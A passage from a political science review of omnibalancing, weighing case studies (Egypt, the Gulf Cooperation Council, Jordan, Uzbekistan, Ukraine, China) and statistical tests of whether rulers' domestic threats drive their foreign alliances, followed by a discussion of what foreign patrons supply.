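Barnett and Levy argue that Sadat expelled the Soviet advisers, despite his dependence on foreign help, because Soviet help had become less generous. As relations between the superpowers improved, Moscow had less need to compete for allies and began to want payment in hard currency. Meanwhile, Egypt's budget deficit, not counting most defence spending, rose from 194 million Egyptian pounds in 1971 to 315 million in 1972.

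The expulsion was also less drastic than it looked. Egypt kept the Soviet specialists whose equipment its own soldiers could not operate, and put them under Egyptian command. Moscow sent more weapons after Sadat put this pressure on it. He also gained a second supplier when the Saudis began buying Soviet arms for Egypt.

Barnett and Levy play down the difference between Sadat and his predecessor, Gamal Abdel Nasser. They argue that any Egyptian leader in those conditions would have needed more outside help, though they allow that Sadat's temperament shaped how he sought it. One case cannot establish their claim that domestic pressure and personality were each necessary for the expulsion and together sufficient. The financial argument is much stronger, because it explains both the dependence on Moscow and the break with it. It also doesn't require assuming that Sadat cared little about Egypt,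 since he could have sincerely believed that heavy taxation would ruin the country.

Their definition of political stability covers both the survival of state institutions and the ruler's own hold on power, which David keeps separate. The distinction makes little difference to their account, because an Egyptian tax revolt would have threatened both, but it matters a good deal to anyone using that account as evidence for David's theory.

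### The Gulf monarchies form a council

In 1979 a revolution replaced the Shah of Iran with a clerical government. Armed militants then seized the Grand Mosque in Mecca, and members of Saudi Arabia's Shia minority rioted in the east of the kingdom. Iraq invaded Iran in September 1980. In May 1981 Saudi Arabia, Kuwait, Bahrain, Qatar, the United Arab Emirates and Oman founded the Gulf Cooperation Council.

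*The GCC* (Partrick 2011), a London School of Economics paper, describes the Gulf Cooperation Council as an alliance of like-minded states facing growing security threats. Saudi Arabia worried that some of the smaller monarchies would bandwagon with Iraq or Iran, and the smaller monarchies preferred Saudi leadership to that of either country. This account explains the timing well, because the founders formed the council eight months after the Iran-Iraq War began and more than two years after the Iranian revolution.

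Scholars disagree about which danger mattered most. *Gulf Security after 2011* recounts that the early literature measured threats mainly by states' size, wealth, armies and proximity. David Priess then used Walt's broader definition, which adds aggressive intentions, to explain the council as a response to foreign threats. Scott Cooper also defended a version of Walt's theory that treats the state as the actor, and argued that writers who attributed the council to domestic insecurity had misunderstood it.

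Gause concluded from the alliances of 1971 to 1991 that Gulf rulers judge threats mainly by the danger to their regimes. He makes a similar point in *Threats and Threat Perceptions in the Persian Gulf Region*.

Iran after the revolution is a good test of this claim. The new government had purged the Shah's officers and lost its American suppliers, and from September 1980 it was fighting Iraq. Its capacity to attack the monarchies had probably fallen, yet they feared it more. They feared that its calls on Muslims to overthrow kings might appeal to their Shia subjects. A follower of Walt can say that Iran's intentions had become more aggressive, which is one of his four components of threat. But if hostile speeches count as an attack on the state, Walt's theory and omnibalancing become very hard to tell apart.

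The Gulf monarchies cooperated faster on internal security than on joint defence. In December 1981 Bahrain announced that it had stopped a coup plot and blamed Iran. Within a few months Saudi Arabia had signed internal security agreements with most of the other members of the Gulf Cooperation Council. The members also created a small joint force, Peninsula Shield, but it could not save Kuwait in 1990, and they had to rely on the United States and its coalition. In March 2011 Saudi and Emirati forces entered Bahrain under the Peninsula Shield name while its king was putting down mass protests.

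This record suggests that the monarchies found it easiest to cooperate against their own dissidents, but it does not prove that they feared dissidents most. Six small armies could add little to one another's defence against Iran or Iraq, and the smaller members had reason to be wary of a joint army under Saudi command. The monarchies could also expect American help in a war. The Israeli scholar Yoel Guzansky finds that the smaller states mixed balancing against Iran with bandwagoning. A ruler who feared only Iran's army, or only its influence on his subjects, could have done this.

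Walt's *Testing theories of alliance formation* (1988) examines an earlier case from Iran that supports his argument. In 1946 the Soviet Union was backing separatist republics in Iran's Azerbaijani and Kurdish regions, and the communist Tudeh party was strong in the capital. The prime minister, Ahmad Qavam, tried appeasement, promising Moscow an oil concession, subject to parliament's approval, and bringing three Tudeh members into his cabinet.

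Qavam decided in September that concessions had failed. The Shah ordered him to remove the Tudeh ministers on 17 October, before Washington had promised anything definite, and the United States announced a modest arms sale eleven days later. Iranian troops retook Azerbaijan in December. David could count the alignment with Washington as protection from domestic enemies. But the government had first tried the kind of concession he would expect, then resisted the Soviet Union with little assurance of help. Its domestic enemies depended so much on Moscow that it could not appease Moscow while defeating them.

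### Jordan refuses the coalition

In August 1990 Iraq seized and annexed Kuwait, a small monarchy like Jordan. Iraq was also Jordan's neighbour, and it was larger and had a much stronger army. The United States, Saudi Arabia, Egypt and Syria were assembling a coalition against Iraq, and under Walt's theory Jordan had good reason to join. King Hussein instead called for an Arab settlement, criticised the coalition, and stayed out of the war.

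King Hussein of Jordan was politically weak at home. In April 1989 price rises had set off riots in southern towns that had usually been loyal to the crown. That November, Islamists and their allies won more than a third of the seats in the first general election in 22 years. A large part of the population was of Palestinian origin, and many Jordanians admired Saddam Hussein, Iraq's ruler, for defying the United States and Israel. Joining the coalition against Iraq could have brought crowds into the streets against the king.

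The Washington Institute, a US think tank on Middle East policy, described this pressure during the crisis. It expected Saddam to remain in power whatever happened in Kuwait, and to take revenge if the king antagonised him. He could use his army, but he could also exploit his popularity in Jordan, pay the king's opponents or arrange assassinations. Richard Harknett and Jeffrey VanDenBerg later built a theory around such connections, arguing that internal and external threats to Jordan's king were interrelated, so he could not deal with them separately. They called the resulting behaviour omnialignment.

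Jordan also had an economic reason to stay close to Iraq, which Curtis Ryan traces to 1978 in MERIP's *Between Iraq and a Hard Place* (2000). Iraq offered Jordan far more money than Syria, its previous partner, could. During the war with Iran, Jordan became Iraq's main supply route and its main outlet for oil exports. Ryan's later book treats economic support as part of regime security, because a Jordanian king who runs out of foreign money may have to raise prices, as the government did in 1989.

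The economic motive weakened greatly during the crisis. Saudi Arabia cut off oil that had met almost half of Jordan's needs and stopped Jordanian produce from reaching the Gulf, according to The Washington Institute. Washington stopped naming Jordan among the countries that needed economic help because of the crisis. The king probably did not expect all this when he took his position in August, but he kept to it after the costs became clear. This is good evidence that domestic opinion or fear of Iraqi revenge mattered more to him than money.

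Jordan is therefore strong evidence for the regime-security explanation, although it works differently from Ethiopia. Mengistu wanted a patron to help him fight his opponents, whereas the king took a position his opponents already liked. Saddam had little aid to send, so the king's protection came from the popularity of his stance. He changed course once his rule was safer. He made peace with Israel in 1994, and in 1995 he gave refuge to two of Saddam's sons-in-law and turned openly against Saddam. But Iraq was by then much weaker, so a ruler who had given in to Iraqi power would have had the same reason to break with it.

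### Uzbekistan and Ukraine

The former Soviet republics let researchers compare many new states that faced the same strong neighbour. Miller (2002), in *Sources of Inter-State Alignments*, starts from the expectation that the other republics would balance against Russia, because it was by far the strongest state in the region and some of its politicians spoke of restoring the old union. The three small Baltic states did so most firmly, but Ukraine, the most populous republic after Russia, moved from an anti-Russian policy toward a pro-Russian one.

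This fits poorly with the view that weak states bandwagon because they are weak. The Baltic states had other advantages, including governments willing to reform and Western institutions that would eventually admit them, so Miller leaves them outside his framework. That makes his theory less general than the opening puzzle implies.

His framework draws on David's account of internal threats to the leader but adds economic dependence on Russia, which gives even a secure leader a reason to align with Moscow.

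| Threat to the leader at home | High dependence on Russia | Low dependence on Russia |
|---|---|---|
| High | Strongly pro-Russian | Moderately pro-Russian |
| Low | Moderately pro-Russian | Independent, sometimes anti-Russian |

Islam Karimov, who ruled Uzbekistan from 1989, first aligned with Russia and then moved away from it. At independence he had only just defeated his vice-president, Shukurulla Mirsaidov, who had called for a vote of no confidence in him. Civil war then broke out in neighbouring Tajikistan, and Karimov joined Russia's collective security treaty in 1992. By 1995 he had crushed the organised opposition and developed enough oil to end imports from Russia. He refused to let Russian troops guard his borders. In early 1999 he announced he would leave the security treaty, and in April he joined GUAM, a group of former Soviet states that wanted more distance from Moscow.

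Islamist militants entered southern Kyrgyzstan and Uzbekistan's Ferghana Valley in the summers of 1999 and 2000. Karimov softened his policy toward Russia but stayed out of the rapid-reaction force it was setting up with its allies. He also accepted night-vision equipment, sniper rifles and bulletproof vests from China, and in June 2001 he joined the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, which included Russia and China. Miller takes this to confirm that threats at home push a leader toward Moscow.

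The details of the sequence fit omnibalancing less neatly. Bombs killed 16 people in Tashkent, the Uzbek capital, in February 1999, and Karimov called them an attempt on his life. He joined GUAM two months later, although under omnibalancing he should have turned back to Russia. Miller also treats the Tajik war as a threat to Karimov's regime, but it was a foreign war that also endangered the Uzbek state. Walt's theory could explain the early treaty by the war and the later distance from Russia by the war's end.

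After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States wanted bases near Afghanistan. President Bush named the Islamic Movement of Uzbekistan, the main militant group opposing Karimov, in his speech to Congress on 20 September. Karimov then admitted American forces to the Karshi-Khanabad air base in southern Uzbekistan. Miller notes that Russia was no longer the only state willing to help him against the militants. The American war also removed the Taliban, who had sheltered the militants, so the bargain protected Karimov from a foreign enemy as well as a domestic one.

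The American presence in Uzbekistan ended in 2005, although Miller had thought in 2002 that the presence in Central Asia was unlikely to shrink soon. On 13 May 2005, after armed men broke into a prison in Andijan and a large crowd gathered, Karimov's troops opened fire. The government counted 187 dead, and human rights groups estimated several hundred. Washington joined calls for an international inquiry, while Russia and China supported Karimov. In June his government restricted American flights, and in July it gave the United States 180 days to leave. He signed an alliance treaty with Russia in November, a few days before the last American aircraft left.

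This reversal is some of the best evidence for David's argument. The balance of power among the states involved changed little in the weeks between the shooting and the first restrictions on flights, but each power's attitude toward Karimov's rule did change. Popular uprisings had also brought down governments in Georgia, Ukraine and Kyrgyzstan since late 2003, and Karimov suspected the United States of encouraging them. Other sources of friction, including payments for the base and pressure from Russia and China for an American departure, make it hard to say that Andijan alone ended the arrangement, but they explain the timing less well.

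Ukraine's politics were more competitive, and its leaders could not simply jail their rivals. Leonid Kravchuk, the first president, tried to loosen economic ties with Russia even though Ukraine depended on it for cheap energy. Miller's framework predicted that he would be moderately pro-Russian. The economy collapsed, and he lost the 1994 election to Leonid Kuchma, who promised better relations with Moscow. The framework predicted the voters' reaction more accurately than Kravchuk's policy.

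For several years Kuchma took Western loans while cooperating with Russia. Late in 2000 a politician released recordings that seemed to connect Kuchma with the disappearance of Georgiy Gongadze, a journalist whose body had been found outside Kyiv. More than 5,000 people marched to parliament in December to demand his resignation, and between 5,000 and 10,000 protested in March 2001. Vladimir Putin, Russia's president, called the affair an internal Ukrainian matter. Miller reports that Russia was the only country willing to support Kuchma politically, and that he moved closer to it.

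Part of the turn came before the scandal. Kuchma dismissed his pro-Western foreign minister, Borys Tarasyuk, in September, before the recordings came out. Western money was also running short. The International Monetary Fund stopped lending in September 1999 because reform had stalled, resumed in December 2000, and then withheld a payment due in March 2001. In 2000 Ukraine repaid the Fund more than three times what it received. Both of Miller's causes were therefore pushing Kuchma toward Moscow, and it is impossible to tell from this case alone how much each contributed. The shift was not permanent. Kuchma announced in 2002 that Ukraine would seek to join NATO, and the next year he sent troops to Iraq, apparently hoping to repair his standing in Washington.

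Miller returned to the argument in a 2005 article with Arkady Toritsyn, and in a later book he again names internal threats and economic dependence as the strongest influences on alignment. The dissertation describes its two country studies as tests of whether the framework is plausible, which is fair. They support a link between a leader's domestic troubles and his foreign alignment, but in both countries Russia was also the neighbour best placed to help or harm the economy.

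### China's border settlements

A large country's concessions to smaller neighbours are a cleaner test, because weakness cannot explain them. Fravel found that China had been in 23 territorial disputes since 1949 and had offered compromises in 17 of them. It usually received less than half of the disputed land.

China's border compromises came in clusters after crises at home. After the Tibetan revolt of 1959, China settled its borders with Burma and Nepal and offered India a deal. After unrest in the western region of Xinjiang in 1962 and the famine that followed the Great Leap Forward, it reached agreements with North Korea, Mongolia, Pakistan and Afghanistan. It made more compromises after the Tiananmen protests of 1989, and settled with Central Asian states after separatist violence in Xinjiang in the 1990s.

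Fravel explains these clusters by what the neighbours could give in return. They could close their borders to rebels, refuse to shelter exiles and recognise Chinese rule over the restless regions. Chinese leaders gave up land of limited value for help in controlling land they thought essential. When they were in trouble at home, they mostly compromised abroad, contrary to a popular theory that such leaders pick fights abroad to rally their people.

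China did not make concessions everywhere. In 1962, while still recovering from the famine, it went to war with India, which had rejected its offer of a settlement. It has made no comparable concession over Taiwan, whose loss would damage the Communist Party's claim to rule. Foreign rivalry could also explain some of the settlements. China was competing with India, and increasingly with the Soviet Union, so it had reason to win over Pakistan and Mongolia whatever its domestic troubles. That reason is much weaker for Burma, which was neutral and already on good terms with Beijing when it got its settlement in 1960.

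## Do domestic threats lead to alliances? The statistical tests

Scholars tend to write case histories about rulers who did something striking. Mengistu and Karimov attract scholars because they changed patrons, but few people write about rulers who survived a mutiny without signing a treaty. Large data sets include those rulers too, so researchers can use them to test whether domestic danger makes a treaty more likely in general.

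Edry, Johnson and Leeds (2021), in *Threats at Home and Abroad*, studied how countries formed alliances between 1946 and 2009, looking separately at three kinds of treaty. Defence pacts oblige members to fight for each other, consultation pacts oblige them only to confer in a crisis, and neutrality or nonaggression pacts oblige them to stay out of each other's wars or not to attack each other.

Nakamura followed leaders instead of countries. Her data cover about 930 leaders of developing countries between 1945 and 2001, with one observation for each year a leader held office, a little over 5,000 in all. She first tested whether threats in one year predicted a new alliance in the next, using a logit model, which estimates how the odds of a yes-or-no outcome change when one factor changes and the others stay the same. She then tested whether leaders with allies lasted longer, using a hazard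 model, which estimates how a factor changes the rate at which leaders still in office lose power.

### Measuring danger at home and abroad

Both studies measured the danger to a ruler indirectly. Edry and colleagues used conditions that make civil war more likely, chiefly the presence of ethnic groups with no share in national power. Such exclusion usually changes slowly and predates the treaty, so the treaty is unlikely to have caused it. But a group can be excluded for decades without rebelling, and the officers who plan coups often belong to groups that are well represented in the government. The measure therefore captures the danger of rebellion much better than the danger of a coup.

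Nakamura counted events, using a data set that Arthur Banks compiled largely from newspaper reports, and combined them into two indexes. Her index of political threats covers demonstrations, riots, general strikes, coups and assassination attempts. Her index of revolutionary threats covers revolutions, guerrilla warfare, civil war and changes in the type of regime. In her hypotheses, however, she classes coups and assassination attempts as revolutionary threats and rebellion as a political one. Her results follow the indexes, so her findings on political threats include coups.

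Event counts can also misstate the domestic threat a ruler faces. A strict dictatorship may have few demonstrations because people are afraid to hold them, and reporters may miss those that happen. A successful coup raises the index even if it brought the current leader to power.

Nakamura measured foreign danger with a list of strategic rivals, pairs of states that see each other as threatening competitors. She also used the World Bank's category of developing countries in place of David's Third World. That category may include China and the poorer communist states of Europe, all of which David left out.

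### Which threats precede which treaties

Edry and colleagues found that foreign threats lead to defence pacts. Domestic threats that make civil war more likely encourage consultation pacts instead.

Domestic threats can make pacts more likely even if most threatened governments don't sign one. Suppose, with invented figures, a government has a 2% chance of signing a consultation pact in any year, and a domestic threat raises that chance by half, to 3%. Over ten years, its chance of signing at least one would rise from 18% to 26%, so most threatened governments would still have signed none.

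The two kinds of threat are associated with different kinds of treaty, so their effects are hard to compare. The study supports both Walt's view that states facing a dangerous neighbour look for allies who will fight and David's view that domestic danger also drives governments to seek partners. It does not establish which danger usually takes priority for a ruler, though that priority is the more distinctive part of David's theory.

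Nakamura's results are more mixed. In the model that includes all the threats, a one-point rise in the revolutionary index raised the odds of a new alliance in the following year by 24%. A one-point rise in the political index lowered them by 32%, although she had predicted an increase. External threats had no clear link to new alliances.

She takes the lack of a link between external threats and alliances as a sign that omnibalancing is right and balance-of-power theory wrong. That goes too far, because her estimate for external threats is so imprecise that the true effect could be strong in either direction. Part of the problem may be that she grouped defence pacts with ententes, which oblige members to consult or cooperate in a crisis. If foreign threats mainly encourage defence pacts and domestic threats mainly encourage consultation pacts, as Edry and colleagues found, then combining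 the two makes both effects harder to detect.

The negative result for political threats counts somewhat against David's theory, because the index of those threats includes coups. But the index also includes strikes and riots, so it can't isolate the effect of coups.

Nakamura explains the result with an idea from Ayoob. She argues that leaders deliberately let tension build until civil war is close, because developed countries will then send them weapons, and that they form no alliance before that point. This is speculation, because none of her variables measures what leaders intended, and she does not check whether riots in one year tend to precede rebellion and then an alliance some years later. There are simpler explanations. A government can respond to a general strike with concessions or police, and a treaty helps with neither. A coup attempt is usually over in days, whereas an alliance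 can take months to negotiate.

A third possibility is that frightened rulers want allies but cannot get them. *Preventing Coups and Seeking Allies* (McWard and Yoon 2024) examines coup-proofing, the measures that make it harder for a ruler's officers to remove him. Coup-proofing is a useful sign of domestic danger because it reflects the ruler's fear, even if no one has tried to overthrow him. McWard and Yoon found that it makes a nondemocratic regime less likely to form an alliance when its potential partners face serious foreign threats, because an army weakened to protect the ruler is of little use to an ally. When such regimes do find an ally, those under greater foreign threat make more policy concessions to it.

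So a weak link between fear of a coup and alliances could reflect what partners will accept rather than what rulers want. This explanation best fits partners who need military help themselves. A superpower rarely needs a client's army. Washington wanted a communications station from Haile Selassie and an air base from Karimov, and neither required the ruler to have a capable army.

### How firm Nakamura's results are

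Some of Nakamura's findings are weaker than her tables suggest. In her table on alliances, she marks the political and revolutionary indexes as significant at the 5% level when she enters them in separate models, meaning that chance alone would seldom produce such results. But she describes the tests as two-tailed, allowing for an effect in either direction, and on such a test her coefficients and standard errors imply levels of about 6% and 7%. In the combined model, the revolutionary index is significant at the 1% level and the political index at the 5% level.

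The second table, on time in office, uses one-tailed tests, which look for an effect in only one direction and are easier to pass. She marks the results for defence pacts and alliances with the Soviet Union as significant at the 1% level, but both narrowly miss it even on these easier tests.

She also writes that the data support her hypotheses without exception, but her tables contradict this. She expected mixed regimes, which fall between democracy and autocracy, to form more alliances than autocracies, but found no difference. She expected leaders of mixed regimes to be safer in office than autocrats, but they lost power at nearly twice the rate.

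### Why loose pacts suit a ruler with enemies at home

A consultation pact can help a ruler in danger, even though his partner promises only to talk. Against rebels he needs weapons, money and intelligence, which a friendly government can send without having promised to fight, and the pact gives him a recognised channel for asking. A defence pact mainly covers foreign attack, which may not be what he fears.

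His partner also has good reason to avoid a firmer promise. When one state invades another, it is usually clear who attacked whom, but both sides in a civil war can claim to be defending themselves. A ruler who could count on foreign troops would also have less reason to compromise with his opponents, and his ally could end up fighting a war that the ruler might have avoided. A loose pact lets the partner decide whether to intervene when a conflict arises.

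An alliance may also affect other governments. Johnson, Leeds and Savun (2024), in *Alliances and Civil War Intervention*, examine foreign intervention in civil conflicts between 1975 and 2017. They argue that governments have an advantage over rebels because they can make credible international commitments, which can attract military support and deter aid to the rebels. Rebels have much less to offer because they cannot sign a treaty on behalf of the state.

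Edry and colleagues also found that governments were more likely to sign neutrality and nonaggression pacts when an excluded group had large numbers of kin across the border, which fits the argument about deterring aid to rebels. Those kin can shelter and supply fighters, and the neighbouring government can help or stop them. A ruler facing this threat may gain more from a neighbour's promise not to interfere than from a distant ally's promise of help. Mozambique's Nkomati Accord with South Africa was a treaty of this kind, although Renamo's support did not come from ethnic kin.

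This is the statistical result closest to David's claim that rulers appease a secondary enemy to fight the main one. But the design records only that a country formed a pact in a given year, not with whom. The partner could be the hostile neighbour, a friendly state with the same rebels on its territory, or a superpower. Only the first would be appeasement. The second would be two governments cooperating against a common enemy, and Walt could explain it if a foreign state were backing the rebels.

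Nakamura left out treaties with only neutrality or nonaggression provisions, reasoning that they require no active coordination and that leaders who want arms do not prefer them. That is sensible if a ruler mainly needs weapons, but it excludes the treaties most useful to a ruler whose opponents depend on a neighbour.

### Whether leaders with allies last longer

David's theory assumes that the right ally helps a ruler stay in power. Nakamura's second test covers 932 leaders, of whom 817 lost office during the period. In an average year, about 16% of leaders lost office.

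The table converts her coefficients into hazard ratios. A ratio of 0.80 means leaders with that tie lost office at 80% of the rate of otherwise similar leaders without it, and a ratio above 1 means they lost office at a higher rate. The range is the 95% confidence interval, which accounts for chance but not for flaws in the study's design.

| Tie | Hazard ratio | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Any defence pact | 0.80 | 0.66 to 0.98 |
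| Any entente | 0.81 | 0.65 to 1.01 |
| Ally of China | 0.36 | 0.19 to 0.69 |
| Ally of the Soviet Union or Russia | 0.65 | 0.45 to 0.94 |
| Ally of the United Kingdom | 0.97 | 0.74 to 1.26 |
| Ally of France | 1.28 | 0.95 to 1.71 |
| Ally of the United States | 1.38 | 1.13 to 1.68 |

If a leader without a defence pact faces the average risk of 16% a year, a ratio of 0.80 lowers it to about 13%. His chance of lasting five years rises from 42% to 50%. In the earlier invented example of a ruler deciding whether to side with a strong power, a patron who cut domestic risk by a fifth was worth having only if that risk was above 13.6% a year. By that rough standard, a defence pact would help many of these leaders, but not by much.

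The figure for China is striking but probably rests on very few leaders, because China had hardly any formal allies in the developing world. The main one was North Korea, which signed a defence treaty with China in 1961 and was ruled by Kim Il-sung until he died in 1994. A handful of communist rulers who faced no elections and had killed or jailed their rivals would produce a low ratio whatever Beijing did for them.

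Alliance with the United States, by contrast, is associated with a higher risk of losing office, with a hazard ratio of 1.38. Nakamura suggests that American military training spreads democratic ideas that make autocrats easier to remove, but geography may explain the result equally well. Most Latin American governments were American allies under the Rio Treaty of 1947, and leaders in that region often left office quickly, through coups or at the end of a fixed term. In the defence-pact model, being in Latin America is by itself associated with a hazard ratio of 1.60, but Nakamura seems to have left that control out of the model for American allies. If she counted the Rio Treaty, the ratio of 1.38 may largely reflect the difference between Latin America and everywhere else.

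Her results for American aid, which start in 1972, are too weak to settle the question. Military aid is associated with a lower risk of losing office in one model, but only at the 10% level on a one-tailed test. In the next model, the printed coefficient is a seventh of its standard error but is still starred as significant, which looks like a misprint. Economic aid has no clear effect.

The larger difficulty is reverse causation. Foreign governments prefer partners who will still be in office next year, so a leader may have allies because he is already secure. The hazard model reduces this problem by comparing leaders who have served equally long, but it cannot remove differences that a foreign embassy could see and the data do not record. There is also a bias in the other direction. Nakamura holds riots, coups and rebellions constant when she estimates the effect of alliances, so if an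 ally protects a ruler partly by preventing rebellions, her estimate leaves out some of that protection.

She also appears to treat an election defeat the same as a coup, although David's reasoning depends on the difference. A better test would look only at violent or irregular removals, and studies of what patrons actually supply come closer to that.

### Alignment without a treaty

David wrote about alignment, which includes arms, money and diplomatic backing, but both sets of researchers counted formal alliances, so their tests leave out some of his best evidence. Mengistu's secret arms deal with Moscow in December 1976 was not an alliance. Sadat moved to Washington without a defence treaty, and Karimov let American forces use Karshi-Khanabad without becoming a treaty ally. A researcher who looked only for new alliances would miss each change of side or date it to a later treaty.

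Alliance counts also miss a growing share of ordinary security cooperation. Governments now sign about 50 defence cooperation agreements a year, and nearly a thousand are in force. These bilateral treaties arrange training, arms purchases and joint exercises without a promise to fight. They suit a ruler who wants to keep his army content, but neither study counts them unless they also contain an alliance obligation.

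Both studies also concentrate on the year a country forms an alliance. A ruler who keeps an old patron through a rebellion adds nothing to the count of new alliances, even if he survives because of the patron's support.

The data also cannot separate a ruler's interests from his country's. An excluded group that wants independence threatens both the state's territory and its ruler, so a leader who signed a pact to prevent secession might be acting as Waltz would expect. These measures are worst at capturing coups, which are the clearest case of a danger to the ruler alone.

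A statistical test of David's whole claim would need yearly data on each ruler's arms suppliers, lenders and foreign bases, listed by partner, and on the powers that ruler turned down.

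## What foreign patrons supply and whether it keeps rulers in power

Nakamura's survival estimates group all defence pacts together, but a patron may send tanks, pay the army's wages or post its own soldiers outside the palace. Each kind of help protects a ruler against some enemies but does little against others, and most can also harm him.

### Seven kinds of help

| Help | Threat it mainly reduces | How it can backfire |
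|---|---|---|
| Arms | Insurgency | Strengthens the officers who could stage a coup |
| Money | Coup and revolt | Leaves the ruler without income if the patron stops paying |
| Troops or guards | Coup | Gives a foreign government the means to remove him |
| Intelligence on plotters | Coup | The patron can keep a warning to itself |
| Police training | Revolt | Abuses by the police create new opponents |
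| Diplomatic cover | Revolt, and foreign help for rebels | Makes the ruler look like a foreign instrument |
| Refusal to shelter his enemies | Insurgency | The host can let them back, or they may find a better refuge |

Foreign weapons are most useful against guerrillas. They do little against a coup, because the officers who would stage one command the new tanks. Money is more flexible, since a ruler can use it to pay soldiers who might otherwise mutiny or to keep bread cheap enough to prevent riots. It also lets him avoid taxing his subjects, which attracted Egypt's leaders, but leaves him with little other revenue if the aid stops. Money protects a ruler only if it reaches the right people. Western governments supported Mobutu Sese Seko of Zaire for decades, yet in September 1991 his unpaid paratroopers mutinied and looted the capital.

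Foreign troops are the most direct protection against a coup, since local plotters can rarely recruit them. When Gabonese soldiers overthrew President Léon M'ba in February 1964, French troops put him back in office within two days. But foreign troops can also remove a ruler. Hafizullah Amin, the communist ruler of Afghanistan, repeatedly asked Moscow for soldiers. They came in December 1979, and Soviet special forces stormed his palace and killed him.

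A patron's intelligence service may learn of a plot that the ruler's own officers are hiding from him, but it does not have to warn him. In 1963 American officials in Saigon knew that South Vietnamese generals were planning to overthrow President Ngo Dinh Diem. They told the generals that Washington would not try to stop them, and the plotters killed Diem that November.

The Shah of Iran received almost every kind of American help, and several of its side effects later hurt him. The CIA helped set up his security police, SAVAK, in 1957. SAVAK suppressed the organised opposition for two decades, but its use of torture became one of the chief grievances of the revolution. In 1964 Iran's parliament gave American military personnel immunity from Iranian courts. Ruhollah Khomeini, a senior cleric, denounced the law as a surrender of the country's independence, and the Shah exiled him. In October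 1978 Iraq expelled Khomeini at Iran's urging. He moved to a village near Paris, where foreign journalists could reach him far more easily than in Iraq, and he returned to Tehran within four months.

Help against domestic rivals can also come from an enemy. In 1975 Iran was arming a Kurdish revolt in northern Iraq. Iraq gave up its claim to the whole of the Shatt al-Arab, the river on the two countries' southern border, and in exchange Iran cut off the Kurds. The revolt collapsed within weeks. The settlement lasted until 1980, when Iraq renounced it and invaded Iran.

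### What the ruler pays

Patrons usually want something a ruler can grant by himself, such as a base, a vote at the United Nations, access to minerals or a change of policy toward another state. Agreements with Gabon in 1960 gave France priority in buying the country's uranium and other strategic materials, four years before French troops rescued M'ba.

The political scientist James Morrow modelled this kind of exchange in *Alliances and Asymmetry*, published in 1991, the same year as David's article. Earlier scholars had mostly described allies as pooling their strength against a common enemy, so that each gains security. Morrow assumed that governments want both security, the ability to keep the parts of the existing order they like, and autonomy, the freedom to pursue changes they want. A strong state with security to spare can give some to a weak state in exchange for some of the weak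 state's autonomy.

A weak state and a strong one can both gain by exchanging autonomy for protection. In an example with invented scores, each government tries to maximise its security multiplied by its autonomy. The weak state has 4 units of security and 9 of autonomy, for a score of 36, and the strong state has 16 and 9, for a score of 144. The weak state grants bases and follows the strong state's foreign policy, which transfers 2 units of autonomy to its partner. In return, the strong state gives up 2 units of its own security to protect the weak one. The weak state's score rises to 6 × 7 = 42 and the strong state's to 14 × 11 = 154. If two states each started with 6 units of both, the same exchange would lower each one's score from 36 to 32.

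Morrow inferred that these unequal alliances should be easier to form and should last longer than alliances in which both sides want the same thing. He found support for both predictions in alliances from 1815 to 1965. Most of those years predate the postcolonial states, so his test has limited bearing on the rulers David had in mind.

In Morrow's model, security means the country's security. If a ruler seeks his own safety instead, as David expects, the exchange looks better to him than to his subjects, because he receives the protection and they share the loss of autonomy. In a 2007 article, *Foreign Aid and Policy Concessions*, Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and Alastair Smith explain how little aid it can take to buy such a ruler's consent. They use selectorate theory, which starts from the number of people a leader has to please. The winning coalition is the group whose support keeps him in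 office, and the selectorate is the larger group from which he could replace its members. A dictator may need the support of a few thousand officers and officials, whereas an elected president needs millions of voters.

Suppose a foreign base harms each citizen, through lost independence or pride, as much as losing $10 would. A dictator with a coalition of 2,000 could compensate his supporters with $20,000, while an elected leader with a coalition of 2 million would need $20 million. If a patron offered $5 million, the elected leader could not fully compensate the coalition, but the dictator would have $4.98 million left to spend on staying in power.

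Bueno de Mesquita and Smith predicted that leaders with small coalitions would be more likely to receive aid, but that leaders with large coalitions would receive more when they did get aid. They report that American aid since the Second World War fits both predictions. They also use the model to explain why many people in poor countries dislike the United States, arguing that its aid pays rulers for policies their people oppose.

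The arithmetic leaves out what people outside the coalition may do. The concession harms them and gives them nothing in return, and in David's theory they may riot or join a rebellion. The 1964 immunity law pleased the American government and did not trouble the Shah's officers, but it gave Khomeini one of his best arguments.

### Soviet and American clients compared

The political scientist Adam Casey found in *The Durability of Client Regimes* (2020) that only Soviet support lowered a client regime's risk of collapse. Support from the United States, France or Britain had no association with survival. Casey used a new data set of all autocratic client regimes between 1946 and 2010. Most writers had assumed that great-power support helps dictatorships survive.

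Casey expanded the argument in a book, *Up in Arms* (2024), and explained it in a podcast interview, Democracy Paradox's *Adam Casey on How Military Aid Can Stabilize and Destabilize Foreign Autocrats* (2024). Foreign-backed dictatorships as a whole lasted slightly longer than others, but the Soviet clients accounted for the entire difference. Regimes with a Western patron lasted about as long as those with none, despite billions of dollars in aid. The main reason was coups. Armies overthrew many American clients, but he found no case of an army overthrowing a Soviet one. Using different data, Nakamura also found that individual leaders allied with Moscow fared better than those allied with Washington.

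That perfect record depends on which regimes count as Soviet clients. Sukarno of Indonesia bought large quantities of Soviet weapons before his generals pushed him aside in 1966 and 1967. Soviet advisers were helping to train Kwame Nkrumah's presidential guard in Ghana when his army and police overthrew him in 1966. Casey cites Nkrumah as a ruler who tried and failed to bring his army under political control. The record would no longer be perfect if rulers like these counted as clients. Counting a regime only once it has mastered its army excludes rulers who fell before they managed to do so.

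Some of Moscow's clients might have lasted without Soviet aid. Cuba's revolutionaries built their own army and won power before any of it arrived, and scholars of revolution have found that regimes with such origins are unusually durable. Casey, who has worked on that research, accepts that some Soviet clients were also revolutionary regimes. He replies that regimes Moscow imposed from outside acquired loyal security forces too.

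Washington may also have chosen clients who were already more likely to fall. It had little interest in Phibun, the field marshal who seized power in Thailand in 1947, until the communist victory in China and the invasion of South Korea made Asia look more dangerous. A patron that takes on clients when a threat grows will see more of them fall. This probably does not explain the whole gap, because Moscow also supported governments fighting civil wars, in Angola, Ethiopia and Afghanistan.

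A more basic limit for testing omnibalancing is that Casey measures the survival of regimes, not leaders. Moscow killed Amin in 1979 and pushed out his successor, Babrak Karmal, in 1986, but the same party continued to rule Afghanistan. A leader who chose a patron purely by how long its client regimes lasted could be replaced while his regime survived.

### Inside the client's army

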